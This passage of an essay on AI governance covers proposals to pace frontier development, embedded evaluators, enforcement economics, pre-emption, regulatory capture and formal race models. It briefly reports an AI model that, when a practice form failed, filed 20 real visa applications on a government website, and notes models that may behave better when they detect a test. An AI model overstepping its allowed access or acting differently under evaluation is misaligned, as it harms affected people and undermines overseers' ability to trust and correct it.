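Finally, several countries could run one laboratory together. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. The proposal resembles the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the US proposed that an international authority control all dangerous atomic work. The Soviet Union rejected it. People often compare such proposals to CERN, the European physics laboratory that 12 countries founded in 1954, but CERN is a weaker precedent because no country had to close its own laboratories to join. A joint AI laboratory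 would need a treaty, and each member would have to pass laws to stop its own companies from competing.

### Planning the speed

The most prominent proposals of 2026 concern how fast companies develop AI. In a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", employees of AI companies called for a slower pace. The letter has no legal force, so its influence depends partly on how much power these employees have within their companies. Galbraith argued that specialists hold the real power in a company, while Sweezy argued that managers can replace them.

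Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, proposes three steps. First, AI companies would embed outside evaluators and give them employee-like access. The companies would then coordinate how fast they advance, and finally governments would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Six days later Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture, in which each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. In October Anthropic gave employee-like access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design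 of the models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risk, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can criticise in public. Other evaluators have less favourable terms. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

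OpenAI followed on 16 November with projects by four outside groups. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and the research company Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training.

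This falls short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

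Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits that the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to stop, whereas METR's main power is to publish.

So far the companies have made progress on observing the pace of AI development but not on slowing it. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), a separate METR study published in November found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The second of Amodei's steps also has a legal problem, because competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to produce less. A government could exempt such an agreement or impose the pace itself. But according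 to Mowshowitz, critics say a bill that Anthropic drafted for Congress would have made it very hard for the government to block a model.

### What planners may get wrong

Friedrich Hayek argued in "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) that no planner can gather the knowledge an economy needs, because it is scattered among millions of people. In his example, if a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and users everywhere economise without having to know why. A planner who distributes chips without prices lacks this signal. A laboratory that could manage with 5,000 chips will ask for 10,000 if they are free, but if each chip costs $30,000, it has a reason to buy only what it needs.

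Acemoglu (2023) doubts that AI could solve this problem by processing all the information for the planner, and adds that even if it could, concentrating power in a central authority would still be dangerous. A better answer to Hayek is that a planner concerned with catastrophe needs to know much less. It could decide on the few largest training runs each year and let the market distribute all other computing power. Prices also leave out the danger to outsiders. Hayek's argument is therefore strong against managing the whole industry from Washington, but weaker against licensing a handful of training runs.

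The Hungarian economist János Kornai identified another problem in the state-owned companies of socialist countries, which he called the soft budget constraint. The state would cover their losses instead of letting them fail. This makes bad projects attractive. Suppose a training run has a 40 percent chance of gaining $10 billion and a 60 percent chance of losing $10 billion. It loses $2 billion on average, so a company that bears its own losses won't do it. If the state will cover half of any loss, the company gains $1 billion on average, so it goes ahead.

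James Galbraith, an economist and John Kenneth's son, counted soft budgets as part of the "accidental genius" of American health care, education and housing, in a passage that Econlib (2008) quotes. The housing example became weaker in September 2008, when the government had to take over the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. A soft budget still has one advantage for AI, because a laboratory that doesn't need revenue can wait a year before it releases a model. Private developers can have soft budgets too. OpenAI's investors, for example, have covered enormous losses.

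Whether a state laboratory would wait depends on what the state wants from it. The Atomic Energy Commission made nuclear weapons and was also responsible for protecting the public from radiation. The US had nine nuclear weapons in 1946 and more than 18,000 in 1960, and fallout from the commission's tests reached people who lived downwind. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Welcome to the Machine* argues that government misconduct is a greater threat than misconduct by private AI companies. Congress can reduce the conflict by having separate agencies promote and regulate a technology, as it did for nuclear power in 1974, almost three decades after creating the commission. Leaving AI in private hands doesn't keep the military out, as the threat against Anthropic showed.

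A single project would also put a great deal of power in a few hands. The Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* warns that a president could influence what a government-run AI tells people. A president who controlled the only advanced AI in the country could do far worse. But a single project would have no domestic rivals to race against. If five developers each had an independent 2 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be almost 10 percent. One equally careful project would reduce that to 2 percent, but people would be less safe overall if it raised the chance of somebody seizing power by more than about 8 percentage points. Nobody can estimate either figure well. A joint laboratory in which several governments had to approve major decisions would be harder for one leader to take control of, though slower to act in an emergency.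 Licensing several developers would avoid a single centre of power, but they would still race each other to some extent.

### A medical model with unknown dangers

Suppose a developer asks permission to train a model that it says will lead to treatments that save 50,000 lives a year. Outside doctors think there is a 20 percent chance this is true, so a year's delay would lead to 10,000 more deaths on average. The model might also help someone start a pandemic that kills 10 million people. A year of safety work would halve that risk.

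If the chance of the pandemic is 1 in 100, waiting saves 50,000 lives on average, and the planner should wait. If it is 1 in 1,000, waiting saves 5,000, and the planner should let the run go ahead. The two choices are equally good at 1 in 500. The planner cannot test whether a model's risk is above or below that level before the model exists, but some people know more about the risk than others.

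| What the planner needs to know | Who could help | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| How capable the model will be | The developer's researchers | They want approval, and forecasts are uncertain |
| Whether it would really speed up treatments | Doctors, drug companies and the agencies that approve drugs | Clinical trials may cause most of the delay |
| Whether a narrower model would do as well | Biologists with no stake in the developer | They may not have the computing power to find out |
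| Whether it could help make a virus or evade control | Evaluators such as SecureBio, METR and Apollo | They depend on the developer for access |
| Whether a foreign rival will train one anyway | Intelligence agencies | They may overstate the threat, and outsiders can't check |

METR's study of Anthropic shows how hard even the first row is. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the range around METR's estimate ran from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Anthropic also redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's view of the risk. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing them would show others how to go faster. That is a fair reason to withhold the findings from the public, but not from a planner who can keep them confidential.

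The planner could approve the first tenth of the training run, have evaluators test the partly trained model, and then decide whether to continue. This would replace some guesses with evidence, though abilities might appear later in training, and a model that can detect a test may behave better during it. The planner could also tell the developer to build a model for medicine alone, without the data on viruses that makes the larger one dangerous. If that model offered most of the benefit, it would probably be the best choice, but the developer might not propose it because a general model can earn more.

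Officials will have their own reasons to block or approve a training run. Voters would blame them for a pandemic they had allowed, but few patients would ever learn that a delayed treatment could have saved them. If the defence ministry wanted the larger model for itself, it would press for approval. Whatever the planner decided, it would need a legal right to see the unredacted evidence and the power to halt the run if the developer refused to stop.

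## What makes a law bind an AI company

A safety law, like a planner's order to halt a training run, achieves nothing if the developer ignores it. A company that would gain by breaking a rule will obey it only if the company knows what the rule requires, someone would notice a violation, the penalty would outweigh the gain, and the authorities are willing to impose that penalty. The company must also be unable to escape the rule by leaving the jurisdiction or getting the rule changed. If any one of these conditions fails, the rule can be useless. For example, a $10 billion fine for secretly training a dangerous model deters nobody if the government cannot detect the training.

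According to Tam's *United States*, the US federal government has mostly relied on voluntary safeguards, while several states have passed laws. The European Union has gone further than either.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What developers have to do | How a breach would come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Test the most capable models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents | The European Commission can demand documents and test models |
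| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, follow it, report critical incidents | Company reports and whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Company reports and a new state office |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits begin in 2028 | Undergo a yearly independent audit | Auditors |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026, voluntary | Accept outside auditors and take precautions against misuse | Auditors, if the companies cooperate |

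Connecticut has a narrower law on whistleblowers and the internal reporting of risks. Several bills in Congress would require audits, incident reports and a way to shut down dangerous systems, but none has passed. No regulator appears to have fined an AI developer under any of these laws by early December 2026. This is weak evidence about how strict regulators will be, since the European Commission had been able to impose fines for only four months.

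### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to "assess and mitigate" serious risks, but it doesn't limit how much risk may remain. A voluntary code of practice supplies some of the detail, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act.

SB 53 lets each large developer write its own safety framework and makes it unlawful for the developer to disregard it. The state can check whether a company kept a specific commitment, such as testing every model for its ability to help make biological weapons, but has little to check if the company promises only "appropriate measures". A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

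The federal position is less clear. In October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but didn't define the consequences. On 4 November its vice chair, Emil Michael, said the government would list all the laws that apply to AI companies within a week or two (Reuters, *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*). Companies can't give much weight to a penalty when the government hasn't told them what it is or which law it comes from.

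### Whether anyone would notice

Much of what the public knows about AI incidents comes from the companies. Hoefer describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to file 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. Anthropic itself reported this to the government and disclosed it in October. AI companies have often revealed such incidents weeks or months later, sometimes only after independent researchers discovered them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

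A company that cares only about money will report an incident if reporting costs less than the expected cost of hiding it. Suppose reporting would lead to $20 million in fines, while hiding the incident would cost $100 million if anyone found out, which has a 10 percent chance of happening. The expected cost of hiding it is $10 million, so the company doesn't report it. The government could make reporting less expensive than hiding by cutting the fine for reported incidents to $5 million, or by raising the penalty for concealment to $300 million, which would leave the fine for the original carelessness unchanged.

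Uren (2026) reports in *Phew! Some Regulatory Relief for AI Hacks* that in November the task force encouraged regulators to be more lenient, for at least 12 months, with organisations that fall victim to AI-powered cyberattacks. The task force said in a statement that strict enforcement could have a "chilling effect on reporting and information sharing".

Accounts differ on who benefits. Uren thinks it makes sense, at least for now, to spare victims whose security was adequate a year ago. CNA reports that the task force discussed relief for critical infrastructure such as banks and energy companies. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, citing Bloomberg, says the aim was to get AI companies to report serious incidents. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, claim the measure protects developers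 from damages over hacks like the one on Hugging Face.

The statement's wording best fits Uren's reading. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* quotes it as referring to organisations that until recently "had reasonable protections in place". That better describes a company that AI agents broke into than the company whose agents did it. Asking regulators to hold back also wouldn't, by itself, stop a victim from suing a developer. Developers could still benefit when they are the victims, for instance if hackers steal a model.

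Outside inspection would make detection depend less on the companies' goodwill. The practices that federal agencies published in October for handling incidents during training are voluntary. Illinois's audits will be compulsory, but a yearly audit is more likely to reveal a missing test report than a dangerous experiment that lasts a weekend.

### Whether breaking the rule pays

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic arithmetic of deterrence in 1968. If p is the probability that the authorities detect and punish a breach, F is the penalty and G is the gain, a company that cares only about money obeys when

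p × F > G

Under the EU AI Act, the maximum fine for the developer of a general-purpose model is 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is more. If OpenAI earned $40 billion in a year, which is its current pace, its maximum fine would be $1.2 billion. The gain from skipping a required test and launching before a rival is unknown, so the table shows how likely punishment would have to be to deter a company at several possible gains.

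| Assumed gain from launching first | Probability of the maximum fine needed to deter |
|---|---|
| $300 million | More than 25% |
| $600 million | More than 50% |
| $1.2 billion | Even certainty only cancels the gain |
| $3 billion | No probability is high enough |

Suppose a company with $40 billion in annual revenue could gain $3 billion by breaking a law that carries a $1.2 billion fine. If the chance of punishment were one in two, the expected fine would be $600 million and the company would come out $2.4 billion ahead. The fine would have to exceed $6 billion, or 15 percent of revenue, to deter it. Even if punishment were certain, the $1.2 billion fine would equal only about 11 days of revenue.

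Rapid growth weakens the fine further, because the fine is based on the previous year's sales. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2025 is $75 million, compared with almost $1 billion for the same months of 2026.

The American fines are much smaller. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. New York will allow $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer that expected to gain $300 million from breaking California's law would lose money only if it were fined the maximum for more than 300 separate violations.

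Besides fining a developer, the Commission can order it to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. If a quarter of OpenAI's sales were in the EU, losing them for three months would cost it $2.5 billion in revenue, about twice the maximum fine. An order issued before launch is an even stronger deterrent, because it removes the gain from breaking the rules. Companies also care about their reputation with customers and staff, and some managers obey the law because it is the law. Becker's formula therefore overstates how often companies will break rules. It is most useful for the case that matters most here, in which a company believes a few weeks' lead is worth billions.

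Fines also fall on shareholders, while the manager who ordered the breach may keep a bonus. Prosecutors can charge managers personally, but only for conduct that is a crime. On 3 December, the Justice Department announced guidance for judging the compliance programmes of companies that develop or use advanced AI, according to EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026). Officials highlighted independent testing and controls on AI agents. Such guidance helps prosecutors decide how to treat a company they already suspect of an offence, but it doesn't make skipping the tests an offence.

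### A promise without an enforcer

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to pause the training of more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

The change was easy to detect because Anthropic announced it. But the penalty, F, was close to zero, since the company faced criticism but no fine. Nine months later, investors valued it at around $2 trillion. Amodei's promise in November to take as long as safety requires is just as easy to withdraw.

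Anthropic's fear that less careful rivals would overtake it was a serious reason for the change, but that reason applied equally in 2023. The company kept its pledge until doing so looked like a disadvantage, which is when a pledge has to hold to prevent anything. SB 53 would not have prevented the change, because it penalizes a developer for ignoring its framework, not for rewriting it.

The White House accord has the same weakness, although more companies signed it. Shorouk News reports that the accord supports independent auditors, precautions against cyber, biological and chemical threats, and measures to deal with unintended behaviour by AI models. Trump called it "morally binding". *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, may let the industry set up its own body to write safety standards.

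Self-regulation can bind companies if the law supports it. American stockbrokers, for example, have to belong to FINRA, a self-regulatory body that can expel them and is supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. By contrast, an AI company that disliked the accord's standards could stop following them.

### Whether the authorities will act

A government that can punish a company may still prefer not to. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company accused of helping to supply restricted Nvidia chips to China. According to The New York Times, Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department says it followed proper procedure. It put Megaspeed on its list of restricted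 companies on 23 November 2026, weeks after the newspaper's reporting caused a scandal. The rule was clear and investigators had suspected a breach, so the delay probably had more to do with how much the government wanted to act.

The Trump administration has given mixed signals about AI developers. Its strategy, the *2025 AI Action Plan* (AGORA, 2025), ordered a review of the Federal Trade Commission's older investigations to make sure they didn't rest on theories of liability that would unduly burden AI. Yet days after the accord, the commission took steps toward legal action against AI companies over product safety, according to Shorouk News.

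The Justice Department created an AI task force in October. Its job is to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement, but also to advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation" (National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026)). It can ask prosecutors around the country to notify it before they open an AI case or bring charges. That could help prosecutors share scarce expertise, or give political appointees an early chance to discourage a case.

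Other enforcers can act when the federal government doesn't. *The Myth of Inevitability* (Rubenstein, 2026) argues that unless Congress acts, states have a political opportunity, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect their citizens. On 18 November, California published recommendations for further laws, including continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026).

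Only California's attorney general can enforce the fines in SB 53, so private groups need other legal grounds to sue. Nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a California court on 12 November to freeze the development of AI that could escape human control (Atkins 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). A court would have to be very bold to order a freeze without a statute that clearly allows it.

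November's midterm elections may change how willing the federal government is to act. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Lau and colleagues report that incoming committee chairs have promised many investigations. The chairs will be able to demand documents and testimony, which should improve detection of violations, but they can't make the president's agencies impose penalties.

### Leaving, or changing the rule

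A developer can avoid the EU AI Act by keeping a model off the European market. This means giving up sales to European customers, unless the company uses the model only internally in the United States. SB 53 covers some of this gap by requiring large developers to report on the catastrophic risks of using their models internally.

Companies more often stay and try to change the rule, which can save them money. If a law would cost a developer $500 million, spending $50 million to raise the chance of defeating it by 20 percentage points saves an expected $100 million. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, who was running for the US Congress. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in 2026 to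 a group that supports AI regulation.

New York's RAISE Act was much weaker by the time it became law. The legislature passed a version with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After companies lobbied against it, Governor Kathy Hochul obtained changes that cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Federal policy has also softened. Trump abandoned a draft executive order that asked developers for 90 days' access to advanced models before release, after the industry complained of overregulation. Two weeks later, in June 2026, he signed one that encourages them to give 30 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

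Pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, could remove several rules at once. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws (FedScoop's *White House gives Congress its AI policy wishlist in new legislative framework*). That December Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a team to challenge such laws (GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development. Google and OpenAI had lobbied for uniform federal rules, according to The Decoder's *White House AI plan hands Big Tech the federal preemption*.

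The companies reasonably argue that fifty different sets of rules are expensive to follow. Whether pre-emption weakens safety depends on what replaces the state laws. Suppose Congress required an audit every two years. Illinois's yearly audits would end if the federal law overrode all state audit laws, but would continue if it overrode only weaker ones. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that a safety group criticised for doing too little about advanced AI. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan is now reworking the FRONTIER Act, her bill with Obernolte, to override only less strict state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December.

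The March framework would also stop states from penalising developers when someone else uses their models unlawfully. If a terrorist used a model to make a virus, a state might be unable to punish the developer for releasing it without safeguards. Mondaq's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* (2026) notes that developers would not have full immunity, because states could still enforce their general laws on fraud and consumer protection. The framework leaves the exact limits unclear.

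Anthropic's draft federal bill would strengthen the law in some ways and weaken it in others. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that large developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and admit registered outside evaluators, who would report imminent dangers within 72 hours. No federal law now requires any of this. But the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and only if that risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control. A danger that was probable but a year away might not qualify. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. The bill would also override some state laws.

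In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the legal scholar Zephyr Teachout describes a pattern in which AI companies warn of catastrophe and then ask for their own regulator, the pre-emption of state laws and an exemption from competition law. The exemption might also let companies slow down together, so the request isn't always made in bad faith. But a regulator that deals with only one industry is easier for that industry to influence.

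Economists call this regulatory capture, after George Stigler's 1971 argument that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their benefit. It can happen without bribery, because regulators may hope to work for the companies later, may have come from them and share their outlook, or may have investments at stake. A draft House resolution alleges that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, was personally invested in at least 449 companies tied to AI while he pushed to remove obstacles to the industry, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*. Sacks has denied having a conflict of interest.

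The government's dependence on the companies' knowledge may be harder to fix than corruption. About every two hours, OpenAI takes in as much money as the yearly budget of the federal centre that tests advanced models. Geller (2026) reports in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the Super Intelligence Force also lacks expertise and initially left out the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency. So Michael is working with the companies on the rules for how they will have to report incidents. The companies know best what can go wrong, but there are questions they would rather not answer.

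### When the state lives on AI revenue

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in "The Intelligence Curse" (2025) that a government could also lose the will to restrain AI companies because it needs their money. States now have a selfish reason to educate their citizens and keep them healthy, since citizens' work produces the wealth that states tax. If AI does the work, the state can collect its revenue from a few companies, and it has less to lose by neglecting everyone else.

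Suppose a government collects $75 of every $100 from taxes on work and $1 from AI companies. A safety rule that cuts its revenue from AI companies by a fifth costs the government 20 cents, while a strike by a tenth of the workforce costs it $7.50. If $15 comes from work and $60 from AI companies instead, the rule costs $12 and the strike $1.50. This shift makes it much harder for the government to restrain the companies and much easier for it to ignore the workers.

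Drago and Laine compare this to countries that depend on oil. Michael Ross's "Does Oil Hinder Democracy?" (2001) examined 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic. One explanation is that governments with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support, so citizens have less reason, and less power, to demand a say. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took over oil income that had mostly gone to foreign companies. If they are right, the danger comes less from the resource than from state control of the income, which AI taxes and public shareholdings would increase.

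Better evidence comes from Brazil, where federal grants to towns jump at certain population sizes. Fernanda Brollo and colleagues (2013) compared towns on either side of these thresholds. The towns with more grant money had more corruption, and their candidates for mayor were less educated. Money that doesn't come from local taxpayers seems to make governments worse even in a democracy, although grants to towns are very different from an economy that runs on AI.

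Norway is the usual counterexample. It found large oil reserves in 1969 and is still one of the most democratic countries in the world. The government puts its oil income into a fund and aims to spend only about 3 percent of the fund's value each year, while Norwegians still pay high taxes. But Norway had a stable democracy and a competent civil service before it had oil. It also still needs its people to work, which Drago and Laine expect AI to change. Norway still licenses new oil exploration despite its concern about climate change, so even a well-run state finds it hard to restrain an industry that brings in so much money.

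Citizens also have votes, which don't depend on what they earn. In an NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates in November. California has more to lose from a decline in AI than any other state, because it relies on income tax from technology workers and investors, yet it passed SB 53. That law is mild, though, and the state's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. Nolan expects lobbying to weaken taxes and laws, and wants strong unions inside AI companies as a further check. Unions could help while developers need their staff, but strikes lose their force if AI can do the strikers' work.

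The United States is far from depending on AI taxes, so Congress could adopt a rule like Norway's with little difficulty now, saving most of any AI revenue and keeping its other taxes. Adopting the rule would be much harder once pensions depended on the money.

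## The argument that regulated AI companies are safer

Even a government that is able and willing to punish AI companies will make people safer only if its rules reduce the danger. The argument that regulation would do this has five premises:

1. An AI developer bears only part of the harm it risks.
2. Competition punishes a developer that slows down to be careful.
3. Some precautions would make a catastrophe less likely, and developers would not take all of them on their own.
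4. A regulator can identify some of these precautions and get developers to take them.
5. Nothing that happens elsewhere as a result cancels the benefit.

It follows that some set of rules would make a catastrophe less likely than having no rules. This conclusion requires only premises 3 to 5. Premises 1 and 2 explain why a company would skip a worthwhile precaution even though a pandemic could kill its own managers.

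Even if regulation can make AI companies safer, a particular law might not, because legislators may choose the wrong rules. Even the best rules might not lower the risk enough. If they cut the chance of a catastrophe from 10 percent to 8, regulated companies would be safer, but many people would still not want anyone to build the technology.

### A race between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the pressure described in the second premise as a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions.

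A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each extra win is worth s × e. The cost is an added risk of ε in the 1/n of races it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when s × e/µ = 1/n, so each team chooses

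s = µ/(en)

or complete safety if µ/(en) is 1 or more. The chance of a disaster is 1 − s. With µ = 1, the results are:

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking risks. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge and trust each other. A higher µ makes the race safer because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

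Their most surprising result is that information makes things worse. If each team knows its own capability, the weak ones take more risks to catch up. If every team knows everyone's capability, the leader can afford only as much safety as its lead allows. With two teams and µ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 67 percent in either case, instead of 50 percent. (There is an exception to the rule about numbers here. If teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams can reduce the risk, because a weak team that takes risks is less likely to win.)

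This counts against making companies publish how capable their unreleased AI models are, though not against making them tell a regulator in confidence. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) cites a theoretical model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slow pace.

### A safety floor for two companies

Take two companies, A and B, with µ and e both equal to 1 and no information about capabilities. A law could require a safety level of at least 0.8 from both companies or only from A.

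| | A's safety | B's safety | B wins | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Floor on both | 0.8 | 0.8 | 50% | 20% |
| Floor on A only | 0.8 | 0.69 | 61% | 27% |

Both companies prefer the common floor to none because it raises each one's expected payoff to 0.40. Without it, each wins half the time with an AI that works half the time, for an expected payoff of 0.25. But if A raised its safety to 0.8 while B stayed at 0.5, A would win only about a quarter of the time and its payoff would fall to 0.20. So a company can sincerely ask for a law while refusing to do voluntarily what the law would require. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, an author of a similar model, makes this point in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026).

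The floor on A alone works surprisingly well because B becomes more careful too. Once A is slower, B can take more precautions and still win more often than before.

That response is less reliable when there are more companies. In Gan's model with N labs, if one lab slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too only if the prize for winning is more than N(N − 2) times what each lab keeps whether or not it wins. This is always true with two labs, but the prize has to be more than three times that amount with three labs and more than eight times with four. If the prize is smaller, the rivals speed up.

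### Whether developers have too little reason to be careful

Gan also compares the strength of the first two premises. The model covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A racing lab will accept another month of delay only if the delay lowers the total hazard (the monthly risk of catastrophe, added up over the period) by at least

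Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the threshold is about 8.3 percent. Competition accounts for 7.5 percentage points of that. If the labs decided together, none would gain a lead and they would take the whole hazard into account, so the threshold would be only 0.25 percent.

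In this scenario, racing labs get through the period in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they take 69 months, and the chance is 6 percent. These figures are not forecasts, because the 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of competition so that labs would race at the assumed speed. The model shows how competition could produce a dangerous pace, but it isn't evidence that competition has done so.

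*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that companies may race to build AGI even when they expect success to do more harm than good. A company that drops out while others race still faces the risk of disaster but gives up its chance of winning.

Some experimental evidence also comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), in which 338 people played a race in pairs. In each round a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. An unsafe move also brought a larger immediate payoff but raised the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so, and players who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead.

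The researchers found these patterns after their planned tests came out negative. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent did not significantly change how often people played unsafely. The setback fell only on the player who took the risk, as in the earlier race model of *To regulate or not* (2019), so the experiment is relevant to the second premise but not the first.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that competition does not always make development less safe, because liability and the benefits of reliable systems can lead developers to be more careful. A developer whose coding agent deletes customers' files will lose customers. But customers have much less reason to leave a developer whose model serves them well, even if it might help a stranger make a virus.

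### Whether regulators know what to require

Critics of the fourth premise usually object that nobody yet knows which precautions work, and that regulators know less than the companies. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments should avoid over-regulation in the short term and build the ability to regulate well later. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh writes that some proposals look great until one traces their effects through a detailed scenario. He works closely with people who want to slow AI down, so his criticism doesn't come from industry.

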